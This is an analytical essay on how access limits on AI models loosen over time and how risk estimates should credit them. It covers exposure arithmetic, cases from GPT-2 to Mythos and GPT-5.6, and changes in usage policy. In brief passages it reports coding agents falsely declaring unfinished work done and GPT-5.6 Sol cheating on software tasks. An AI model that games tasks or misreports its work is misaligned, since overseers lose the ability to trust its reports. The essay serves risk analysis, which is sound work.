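# How AI deployment restrictions loosen over time, and how risk models should credit them

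## Deployment restrictions and the exposure term

AI developers often limit who may use a new model and what it may do, then relax those limits later. In early April 2026, Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Two months later, it put a model of the same class on general sale with new safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

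A deployment restriction limits who can use a model, how much, for what purposes, or with which tools and permissions. These restrictions matter when estimating the harm a model might do through misaligned behaviour, meaning harmful actions that its developer did not intend and nobody asked for. A model used by 50 organisations has fewer occasions to misbehave than one with millions of users, so its risk estimate can reasonably be lower. But if the estimate covers a year and the restriction lasts two months, most of that reduction never happens.

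### What a restriction can limit

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists the controls a developer keeps as long as it serves a model through an API, which lets outside software use the model while it stays on the developer's computers. The list is meant for emergencies, when a company must tighten the terms on a model already in use, but a developer can also use the same controls to set the terms of a launch.

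The simplest restriction limits who can use the model. A developer can bar particular people or groups, or admit only those on a list. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) describes the second approach, in which only listed organisations could use the model through Amazon's cloud service.

Volume limits restrict how many prompts a customer may send in an hour, how many calls a model may make to other software, or how many applications outside firms may build on it. Companies may set these limits for reasons other than safety. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge extra, because it expected more demand than its computers could serve. A company lifts such a limit when it has enough computing capacity, regardless of what it has learned about the model's behaviour.

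A developer can restrict what a model is used for by contract, such as a use policy that forbids high-stakes applications, or by software. For example, Fable 5's filters send requests about cybersecurity, and most of those about biology and chemistry, to an older and weaker model. A developer can also let customers use a model but not fine-tune it (train it further on their own data or tasks). Limits on tools and permissions determine whether the model only answers questions or works as an agent, carrying out multi-step tasks with a browser, a code runner or an email account.

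Developers can combine these. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' examples, outside auditors may fine-tune a model that everyone else must use unmodified. A model can therefore be restricted in some ways and not in others. A company can keep the same list of approved users and still give them a version that runs for days with access to their code.

### Release and access

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) uses "release" for the decision to make some part of an AI system available, and "access" for what people need in order to use it. It sorts those needs into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces and the means to adapt a model) and utility, which includes usable documentation. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Running it even at reduced precision took at least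 eight specialised chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers. GPT-4's weights stayed private, but a closed model like this can easily produce more exposure than an open one, because OpenAI hosted it and customers needed only an account and a few dollars.

A lower price can also widen access without any change to the rules, such as the list of approved users. Mythos Preview cost its partners $25 per million input tokens (word fragments), according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, and Fable 5 went on sale at $10. A price difference that large draws in more use.

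Publishing the weights ends all restrictions at once. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that a developer who hosts a model can monitor and cap its use, cut users off, repair the safeguards or withdraw the model, but can do none of this with a downloaded copy. A developer can also reimpose limits on a hosted model, as Anthropic did when it suspended access to Fable 5 three days after launch, when the US government issued an export control directive. Nobody can recall published weights, and the developer no longer knows how much use to count.

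### Hazard rate times exposure

The arithmetic at the core of a risk estimate is short:

**expected harmful events = hazard rate × exposure**

The hazard rate is the expected number of harmful misaligned actions per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of use in which the model could cause harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) calls it "the opportunity for harm to occur". Fuller models also include severity. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies how often a chain of events starts by the probability that it runs to the end and by the size of the resulting harm.

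Suppose a model commits one harmful misaligned action per million tasks, and that without restrictions its customers would give it 50 million tasks a month. The expected number of harmful actions is then 50 a month. If a restriction removes 90% of that use, five million tasks remain and the expected number falls to 5. The credit a risk model gives a restriction is the fraction by which it lowers its estimate because the restriction is in place, so lowering the estimate from 50 to 5 is a credit of 90%.

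The 90% credit is right only if the remaining tasks are as safe as the ones the restriction removed, and approved users are seldom a random sample. If approved users run long agent jobs on live systems, their tasks might cause four harmful actions per million, while the average across all 50 million tasks is still one per million. Their 5 million tasks would then cause 20 harmful actions, compared with 50 without the restriction, so the correct credit would be 60%.

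In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) adapt the formula banks use to estimate loan losses, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its reach. They warn that these three factors tend to rise together, so multiplying their averages can understate the expected loss. For example, an attacker who hijacks an agent makes harmful actions more likely, harder to undo and wider in reach. In their simulation, which uses illustrative parameters, multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 per customer session, while the true figure was $1,775.

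The credit for a restriction applies to the expected number of harmful actions, but does not always carry over to the chance of at least one. If harmful actions occur independently, cutting the expected number from 50 to five a month still leaves a chance above 99% of at least one that month. If the hazard rate were instead one per billion tasks, the same restriction would cut the monthly chance from about 4.9% to 0.5%, and nearly all the credit would carry over. For a harm so severe that even one occurrence is unacceptable, a restriction helps most when the hazard rate is already low.

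Researchers have measured rates for milder misbehaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 transcripts of coding agents at work and found severe overselling of success, such as declaring unfinished work done, in 1.8% of sessions. At that rate, a million sessions would contain 18,000 cases. Many of these may do no lasting damage, so 1.8% is a hazard rate only if the risk model counts a false report as a harm.

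### What to count

An analyst can count exposure in users, tasks, agent-hours (hours a model spends working as an agent) or actions taken with given permissions, such as edits to live code. The choice can greatly change how much a restriction appears to reduce exposure. Suppose a developer has 100,000 customers. Of these, 90,000 chat with the model and give it 10 tasks a month each. The other 10,000 run it as an agent, each using it for 200 tasks and 50 agent-hours a month. The developer then restricts the model to the 10,000 agent customers.

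| Unit of exposure | Without the restriction | With it | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100,000 | 10,000 | 90% |
| Tasks a month | 2,900,000 | 2,000,000 | 31% |
| Agent-hours a month | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0% |

All of these percentages are correct, but if only an agent can cause the harm, the restriction has achieved nothing. The first Mythos Preview partners were heavy users of this kind. Anthropic reported that each began using the model "at large scale" within weeks, so a count of organisations understates how much the model was used.

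*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) uses self-driving cars to illustrate the general point. A fleet that drives more miles has more chances to crash without being any less safe, so a crash count measures risk only when divided by the right denominator. Researchers often use whatever denominators are available. For example, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses miles driven in California for self-driving cars and estimates the installed base for deepfakes from the popularity of open-source code.

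Converting between units requires further assumptions. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that catastrophic failures must occur less than once per billion flight hours, and give the equivalent as one in 114,155 aircraft years. That figure assumes the aircraft flies continuously. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year would take about 333,000 years to reach a billion hours. Similarly, converting a hazard rate per user to a rate per agent-hour requires a guess at how many agent-hours each user runs, and that number changes as agents improve.

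Agent-hours also differ in what the model is allowed to do. Nagaraj and Lee measure an agent's reach by the records, accounts, systems and money within its scope. They include permissions that normally go unused, because an attack can put them to use. Toh and Jain offer a five-step scale of autonomy, from a system that only responds to prompts to one that can acquire resources or modify its own deployment. A risk model could weight each agent-hour by its place on such a scale. But the scale only ranks the levels, so whoever builds the risk model must decide whether an hour at the top counts as much as ten hours at the bottom or ten thousand.

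### Exposure over time

Use changes from month to month, so each exposure figure needs a date. The expected harm for a year is the sum of each month's hazard rate times that month's exposure. When monthly expected harm rises, use may have grown under unchanged rules, the developer may have relaxed the rules, or the hazard rate may have gone up. An admission list of 50 organisations fixes the number of organisations but doesn't limit how much each one uses the model. If each of them puts ten times as much work through the model, exposure grows tenfold even though no restriction has ended.

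Mengesha and colleagues show how a raw count of harmful conversations can mislead. They estimated that US users sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and about 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, grew about 1.7 times, from 2.4 million to 4 million, but fell from 60% to 33% of the total. The estimates extend OpenAI's published figures to every other chatbot, and after allowing for error, the researchers gave only a 59% probability to this pattern of wider use with less harm per use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also finds that use of AI in general rose substantially faster than incidents. Its incident index mixes actual harms with foiled attempts and lawsuits, and its usage data come mostly from consumer products, so it is weak evidence about agents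 inside companies.

One kind of change can also cause another. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly limit on prompts after a long period of safe use. Home-made agents that used to stall a few minutes into every hour now work. Start-ups sell them to the public, and such agents are soon running a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company changes only a limit on volume, but use grows and shifts towards riskier kinds, so a hazard rate measured under the old limit no longer applies.

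### Lapse and erosion

A restriction lapses when the developer lifts it, replaces the restricted model with an unrestricted one, stops enforcing the rule, or grants exceptions until little of the rule remains. Replacement can make it hard to say whether a restriction has lapsed. Anthropic kept its Mythos models for vetted organisations, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page says the same of the later version 5.1. But Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with more safeguards, so the restriction on the underlying model lapsed in June even though the restriction on the Mythos products held. The underlying model is the better guide to misaligned behaviour, and Anthropic expected Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to be similarly aligned.

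Erosion is a convenient word for any weakening of restrictions over time, though it sounds like decay. A developer may lift a limit because it has become costly or because evidence has shown it to be unnecessary. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that general release would require safeguards that it and, to its knowledge, all other developers had "yet to develop". On 9 June it called its safeguards "now robust enough for a general release", citing over 1,000 hours of outside testing in which nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that lets a user work as if the safeguards were absent. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) stressed how short the interval was between a model too disruptive for any existing safeguard and a public version. The dates are consistent both with Anthropic having finished its safeguards and with it having rushed the release.

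The evidence Anthropic cited for opening access concerned misuse by people. It reported a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of its previous public model. The access limit was meant to keep a dangerous tool from attackers, but it also reduced exposure to misaligned actions. Anthropic lifted it because of progress against attackers.

A tenfold rise in exposure raises expected harm tenfold if the restriction lapsed only because it became more costly to keep, but leaves expected harm unchanged if better safeguards have cut the hazard rate to a tenth. A clean record under restriction is weaker evidence of a low hazard rate than it looks, because the restriction also reduces the number of tasks observed. Five million tasks without a harmful action rule out, at 95% confidence, only hazard rates above about 0.6 per million tasks. At 50 million tasks a month, a rate of 0.6 per million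 would still produce about 30 harmful actions a month.

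## How long announced access limits have lasted

Access limits on well-known AI models have lasted from 12 days to about 17 months. Most ended when the developer opened the model to the public, and one ended in a leak. The limit on Anthropic's Mythos models either ended after nine weeks or is still in place after eight months, depending on what counts as the end.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues any text a user gives it. OpenAI held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and published a version about 8% of that size. It explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use the model to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale".

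OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 over nine months. It published a six-month review, *GPT-2* (2019), with the third of the four versions, and released the full model in November, as ADTmag reported in *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019).

| Version (parameters) | Released | Days after announcement | Credibility score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 14 February 2019 | 0 | not tested |
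| 355 million | May 2019 | 76–106 | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 20 August 2019 | 187 | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 5 November 2019 | 264 | 6.91 |

In the meantime, research groups at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin studied the unreleased versions of GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises their contract with OpenAI. Partners could use the model only for approved, non-commercial research. They had to report every four weeks and show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher.

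The credibility scores come from one of these partnerships. Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain had each of the three larger versions write 300 news stories, all from the same opening sentence of a New York Times article about a North Korean cargo ship. For each version, 200 people read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

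OpenAI wrote that these results made it more inclined to release the full model, which scored only 0.19 points above the 774-million-parameter version already public. The difference was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain expected that it would be in a larger survey. The full model's best stories were also better, with 19 of its 200 readers giving perfect marks, against 14 for the 774-million version. The full model scored 0.84 points above the 355-million version, a statistically significant difference. A developer that compares each release only with the previous one can release a full model without any single step looking large.

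By contrast, an earlier Cornell survey found that 72% of one group of readers considered GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In the August post announcing the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI wrote that such findings made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse". Its staff had monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but nobody writing the code to do it, and even the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that such monitoring cannot show what governments or sophisticated criminals are doing. The monitoring also covered a period when the public had only the smaller versions, so the finding was weaker evidence about the full model.

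The Middlebury group fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. All this research concerned what people might do with the model. GPT-2 only produced text, so its nine months of restriction show how long an access limit lasted but provide almost no evidence about misaligned actions.

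By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One student in Munich planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published a full-size copy, described in *OpenGPT-2*. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and stressed that two master's students with no experience in language modelling could do the work. Their post mentions the release of 20 August, and MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) discussed the copy on 29 August. Anyone worried about fake news could therefore date the end of the restriction to day 196 at the latest, 68 days before OpenAI published its own full-size model. For misaligned behaviour, the date of OpenAI's own release is the better one, because a copy trained by someone else may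 behave differently.

OpenAI's posts don't support the common account that it released the full GPT-2 model sooner than it had intended. In February the company said it was not releasing the trained model and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, but it gave no release schedule. In May it adopted staged release, which means publishing a model in steps, with time between them to study the effects. In August it said it planned to publish the full model "in a few months" unless partners' findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version led it to reconsider, and it published the model 77 days later.

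OpenAI changed its position in May, when it introduced a plan to lift the restriction in steps. Someone assessing the restriction in February would have found no end date. MIT Technology Review called the plan a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance on withholding the model. In November, however, OpenAI wrote that it had continued with its "original staged release plan", and Solaiman and colleagues describe the whole nine months as a staged release.

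### Waiting lists and a leak

OpenAI kept the weights of its next language model, GPT-3, private. From June 2020, it offered the model through an API to developers admitted from a waiting list. It dropped the list on 18 November 2021, about 17 months later. OpenAI (2021) credited "progress with safeguards", including models that followed instructions better and a free filter for harmful content.

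Tens of thousands of developers were already using the API when OpenAI ended the waiting list. The list had slowed growth in use but had not capped it. Other restrictions remained. Developers still had to be in a supported country, and OpenAI still banned uses such as political campaigning and adult content, though it said it expected to allow more uses over time.

DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, opened faster. *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) gives both March and April 2022 as the start of the research preview, which began with 200 artists, researchers and trusted users. OpenAI then admitted 1,000 people a week, and later started a paid test version that admitted more than a million. When it removed the waiting list in September, more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day. OpenAI said that observing real use had helped it build filters better at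 rejecting sexual and violent content.

The number of users rose 7,500-fold while the waiting list was in force. A risk model that treated the list as a constant restriction until September would have been badly wrong by summer, even with the right end date. For a limit that admits people in batches, the analyst needs the number admitted at each date.

Stability AI also planned to release its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in stages. In 2022 it offered a version on its own computers, with the weights to be published later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after that first release. It also notes that staged releases have no standard length, and that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

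### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In the system card, which reports the model's tests, Anthropic said it had decided not to make the model generally available because of the large increase in capabilities. It offered the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 12 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Anthropic itself, and mentions more than 40 other organisations.

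Anthropic also paid for much of the partners' heavy use, committing up to $100 million in usage credits. At Mythos Preview's prices, that would buy 4 trillion input tokens or 800 billion output tokens. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities.

On 2 June, day 56, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, roughly quadrupling the list. The new members included power, water and healthcare companies. Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. The list was still short, but its members were using the model on some of the world's most sensitive software.

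Anthropic said from the start that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available. A statement quoted by the AI vendor WaveSpeed gave the company's "eventual goal" as letting users deploy models of that class safely and at scale. Anthropic reached that goal on 9 June, day 63, when it released Fable 5 to the public. On the same day, Glasswing partners could move from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards.

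Vetted access to the Mythos models has continued since then, and more organisations can now apply. On 9 June an Anthropic representative told Axios that there was no clear timeline for a broader trusted-access programme, which would give vetted users a model with fewer safeguards than the public version. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published 119 days later on 6 October, set up three levels of access for qualifying security professionals, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and later models. The public models continued to block most cybersecurity work.

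On 9 November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 to approved security and life sciences organisations, at the same price as the public Fable 5.2. On 30 November it extended access to verified government security teams through Amazon's cloud for the US public sector (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). As of 5 December, the access limit is still in force, 242 days after it began. But the programme, which started with about 50 chosen organisations, now takes applications, and Mythos no longer costs more than the public model.

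### The government restrictions of June 2026

Fable 5 was on general sale for three days before Anthropic suspended it. On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

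The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that demonstrated an exploit for one of them. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities and all of them could write the same demonstration. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, came to a similar view after reviewing an analysis of the Amazon research. He told reporters that almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the government's action (ABC News, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026).

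The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, more than 100 of them according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable (Constantin, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*, 2026). The controls ended on 30 June, and the public regained Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic was then still negotiating Mythos 5 access for other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad, so for a time fewer organisations could use it than before the directive.

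Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also stopped more harmless coding requests. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that the safeguards were very strong. The decisions to start and end the suspension, like the original limit on Mythos Preview, were based on the risk of misuse by people, not misaligned behaviour.

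The government had the same concern about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before launch. At its request, OpenAI released the three GPT-5.6 models on 26 June to a small group of trusted partners, roughly 20 customers according to ABC News. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called this a "short-term step" and promised general availability "in the coming weeks". Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026) reported that OpenAI opened all three models in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

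GPT-5.6 also shows that an access limit can have little to do with misaligned behaviour. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, caught GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three, cheating on software tasks at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI appeared able to detect such behaviour. But the government had asked for the preview because of cybersecurity, and OpenAI ended it roughly on the announced schedule.

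### Comparing the cases

| Restriction | Who had access | Reason for the limit | Reason for lifting it | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full model | Research partners | Fake news, impersonation, spam | Small gain in credibility, no strong evidence of misuse | 14 February – 5 November 2019 | 264 |
| GPT-3 API waiting list | Approved developers, eventually tens of thousands | Safeguards still in development | Better safeguards | June 2020 – 18 November 2021 | about 520 |
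| DALL·E 2 waiting list | 200 people, rising to over 1.5 million | Learning how people use and misuse it | Better filters | Spring – September 2022 | about 180 |
| Stable Diffusion weights | No outside downloads; public used a hosted version | Planned staged release | None (leak) | 2022 | 12 |
| Mythos Preview and successors | About 50 organisations, then about 200, then approved applicants | Cyber capabilities | New safeguards, for the public version only | From 7 April 2026 | 63, or 242 and continuing |
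| Fable 5 suspension | Nobody | Government directive | New filter and government approval | 12 June – 1 July 2026 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 preview | About 20 customers | Government request | Planned from the start | 26 June – 9 July 2026 | 13 |

The three shortest entries are the leak and the two government interventions. Limits that developers set and lifted by choice lasted months. If Mythos's limit counts as lifted on day 63, it was the shortest of these, lasting about a third as long as DALL·E 2's. Developers may now be moving faster, but one case can't establish a trend.

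When companies forecast how long a limit would last, their forecasts were fairly accurate. OpenAI said "a few months" for the full GPT-2 and took 77 days, then said "the coming weeks" for GPT-5.6 and took 13 days. Statements without a timetable were much less useful. Anthropic's post of 2 June gave no date for general release, which came a week later. Anthropic also planned to expand trusted access to Mythos 5 "soon", but didn't have a three-level programme until October.

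A US executive order of June 2026 may make some future limits more predictable. It set up a voluntary framework that lets officials examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. If developers follow it, many new models will have a restricted period of a few weeks.

### When the end is unclear

The Mythos entry has two durations because the limit on the most capable version hasn't ended. Statisticians call such a case censored, because the limit has lasted at least 242 days but its total length isn't yet known. The right entry is "more than 242 days", since leaving it out would discard a long-lived restriction and recording it as exactly 242 days would treat the limit as having ended today.

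An analyst could classify Mythos Preview in at least three ways. Because there are only seven cases, the choice greatly changes the median duration, which is shown in the last column.

| How Mythos Preview is coded | What happened | Entry in days | Median of the seven cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifted | A model of the same class went on general sale on 9 June | 63 | 63 |
| Replaced | Partners could move to Mythos 5, also restricted, on 9 June | more than 63 | between 63 and about 180 |
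| Still in force | Only vetted organisations can use Mythos models | more than 242 | about 180 |

The median is the fourth-shortest of the seven durations. If the Mythos restriction ended on day 63, the median is 63 days. If it is still in force, it has already outlasted DALL·E 2's waiting list, so the median is the duration of that waiting list, however long the Mythos restriction lasts. If the Mythos restriction is coded as replaced, the median is uncertain, because observation stops at day 63 and the restriction might have ended at any time after that.

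Whether to code the restriction as lifted depends on the harm being modelled. Someone estimating cyberattack risk has reason to treat it as still in force, because the public version blocks the dangerous requests. For misaligned behaviour, the underlying model matters more than the product, and Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never switched to the weaker model, so "lifted" is more accurate.

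The end date could also be set later, because the public had Fable 5 for three days in June, lost access for 19 days, and has had it since 1 July. An analyst who counts to the start of lasting public access would record 85 days. For an estimate of expected harm, it is simpler to add up exposure day by day than to choose a single end date. The total would include three days of public use before the suspension and none during it.

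### Missing cases

The seven cases are not a random sample, because all of them are famous. A limit makes news when a company announces it with a warning or when it ends dramatically. Small tests that open to everyone after a fortnight get little attention, and models that a company tests privately and never releases get even less. Including the small tests would shorten the typical duration and including the unreleased models would lengthen it, but it is hard to know which omission has the larger effect.

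Limits that are still in place are easy to overlook. In March 2024 OpenAI showed Voice Engine, a tool that imitates a person's voice from a short recording, to a small group of partners. A year later it had still not released the tool. If Voice Engine remains unreleased, that limit has lasted longer than any in the table. The table includes no restriction that began between late 2022 and April 2026, so it omits most of the period when chatbots and agents became mass products.

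Averaging only completed cases can also understate how long recent limits last, because it leaves out those still in force. Suppose developers impose ten limits on the same day, five lasting 30 days and five lasting 600. The true average is 315 days, but an observer who lists the completed cases after 240 days will find only the five short ones and report an average of 30. The same bias can affect limits from 2026, since any that began in April and have already ended must have lasted less than eight months.

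Listing the limits in force today produces the opposite error. If developers started one 30-day limit and one 600-day limit every month, on a typical day about 20 of the long ones would be in force for every short one. Someone who looked only at that day's list would conclude that nearly all limits last 600 days, although half last only 30.

The cases are not independent. Four of the seven come from OpenAI, and the Fable 5 suspension and the GPT-5.6 preview both arose from the same government's cybersecurity concerns in the same month. Counting those two separately makes weeks-long limits look more common than the evidence warrants.

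A better sample would include every model that the main developers announced over several years. A researcher could record each access limit on the day it began and follow all the limits to the same cut-off date, marking those still in force as censored. This would capture little-known cases as well as famous ones, though it would still miss models that companies never announced.

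## How written policies on access have changed

Companies also set terms of access in written policies, which apply to all customers and usually outlast any one model. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) includes a changelog with 14 entries, from February 2021 to October 2026. The changelog is a better sample than a list of famous launches because it records small changes as well as large ones. But OpenAI writes the entries itself, and the text of a rule shows only what the company permits, not how many customers use the permission or how often the company enforces the rule.

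### From approval to monitoring

When OpenAI opened its API in 2020, developers needed access to the models and separate approval for each application they built. OpenAI described this "mandatory production review" in its launch announcement, last updated that September. Reviewers asked who would use an application, how risky it was and how open-ended it was. Open-endedness was a key factor because a tool that produces large amounts of text from any prompt is easier to misuse than one with a fixed task.

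OpenAI's review form, since retired, asked developers for a video of each feature, no longer than two minutes, with at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. They also had to state how much text a user could enter and receive, and what precautions they took, such as rate limits or human checks. OpenAI usually replied within two business days with an approval, a refusal or a request for more information. In *Exploring GPT-3*, Tingiris (2021) warned developers that they could not know whether OpenAI would allow an application until it was reviewed. Tingiris judged that the book's sample program, which answered questions from a file of prepared answers, fell into the category OpenAI called "almost always approvable", but could not promise that it would be approved.

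OpenAI kept reviewing developers' applications after it dropped the GPT-3 waiting list in November 2021. In June 2022 it sorted applications into categories, each with its own requirements. From 25 October 2022, developers still had to submit their applications but could launch them without waiting for an answer, provided they followed the policies. On 9 November, OpenAI stopped asking developers to register applications. It said it would instead watch for violations with "a combination of automated and manual methods". A thread on its developer forum, *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, quotes the company's explanation that this would prevent misuse more effectively and reduce "up-front friction for developers".

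OpenAI replaced a check before use with monitoring afterwards. Suppose an application that breaks the rules handles 10,000 conversations a day. A reviewer who refuses it prevents all of them, while a monitoring team that takes five days to find it and shut it down lets 50,000 through. But a reviewer sees only a form and a short video, and monitoring covers what people actually do with the application, including after the developer changes it. OpenAI may well have been right that monitoring catches more misuse.

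The change looks worse for estimates of misaligned behaviour. Whatever its purpose, the review reduced exposure by keeping some applications off the market and pushing the rest towards narrow tasks and short outputs. Monitoring customers for policy violations allows the use that the review prevented, and it reduces harm from misaligned actions only if it also detects misbehaviour by the model.

### Project December and the chatbot rules

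Some applications launched without going through the review. In 2020 Jason Rohrer, a game designer, used a borrowed test credential to connect GPT-3 to a public website called Project December. For $5, visitors could talk to ready-made characters, such as a companion named Samantha, or create their own from a short description and one sample line of speech. One user made about 125 characters. Another, Joshua Barbeau, created an imitation of his late fiancée, and the San Francisco Chronicle published his story in July 2021.

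Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity when the story brought new visitors. Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021) reports that within days OpenAI raised concerns about racist and overtly sexual characters. It told Rohrer to dilute the project or close it, and required an automated monitoring tool. Rohrer told CodeNewbie that OpenAI wanted him to record every conversation and flag some of them, which he considered a gross violation of privacy. He refused, and on 1 September he published OpenAI's notice that it was cutting him off. He acknowledged that the project had existed only by "flying under OpenAI's radar".

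According to Rohrer, OpenAI feared that a chatbot might tell someone how to vote or encourage a depressed user to commit suicide. An explanation taken from OpenAI's documentation, posted in another forum thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, lists similar dangers, including false medical information and encouragement of self-harm. A model can do these things without any user intending to misuse it, so the chatbot rules had more to do with misaligned behaviour than the limits on GPT-2 or Mythos Preview did.

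It is harder to establish what the rules banned. A third thread, *Safety guidance*, quotes OpenAI's "use-case guidelines", a name the company used until 15 November 2021. They banned flirtatious, romantic and sexual chatbots. Friendship bots that could discuss any topic had to meet a "very high bar", and OpenAI occasionally approved other social chatbots if the developer strictly limited their topics. Yet in the same thread, an OpenAI staff member called open-ended chatbots "a disallowed use case". When a developer responded by quoting the guidelines, the reply was that the bar would be high. A question-and-answer post, *Is it allowed if I use the API*, answers with an unqualified no, citing the risks of attachment, misuse, and medical or legal advice.

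OpenAI appears to have banned romantic chatbots and discouraged open-ended ones so strongly that few developers could expect approval. An analyst who read only the guidelines would record open-ended chat as restricted, while one who relied on the forum answer would record it as banned.

On 30 November 2022, 15 months after Rohrer's notice, OpenAI released ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot that anyone could use. OpenAI controlled its answers through training. *‘I can’t answer that’* (Kopytoff, 2023) describes guidelines under which ChatGPT should refuse requests for pornography and, on subjects such as racism, present other people's viewpoints without judging groups. OpenAI also ran the service itself, so it could monitor conversations, which Rohrer had refused to do.

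OpenAI's chatbot rules applied to outside developers and not to OpenAI itself, so ChatGPT did not break them. Anyone who had treated those rules as a limit on how many people would hold open-ended conversations with OpenAI's models would have been badly wrong, even if OpenAI had never changed them.

The ban on romantic chatbots lasted longer. When OpenAI opened a store for customised chatbots in January 2024, it barred chatbots aimed at "fostering romantic companionship", according to *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024). OpenAI's general policies of October 2025 and November 2026 contain no such ban for adults.

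### Military use

Bai's memo covers OpenAI's policy rewrite of 10 January 2024, which OpenAI described in its changelog as an effort "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". Before the rewrite, the policy listed military use and warfare among disallowed activities. The Intercept reported two days after the rewrite that OpenAI had removed this wording. The new policy still prohibited customers from using the service to "develop or use weapons", according to a copy on WiredWhite. It no longer explicitly prohibited military work that did not involve weapons or harm, such as routine administration.

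Bai's memo for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in companies' terms, describes the new universal rules as the old restrictions rephrased, with added examples. It does not mention military use. Someone who relied on OpenAI's changelog or this independent summary, without comparing the two full texts, would have missed the change.

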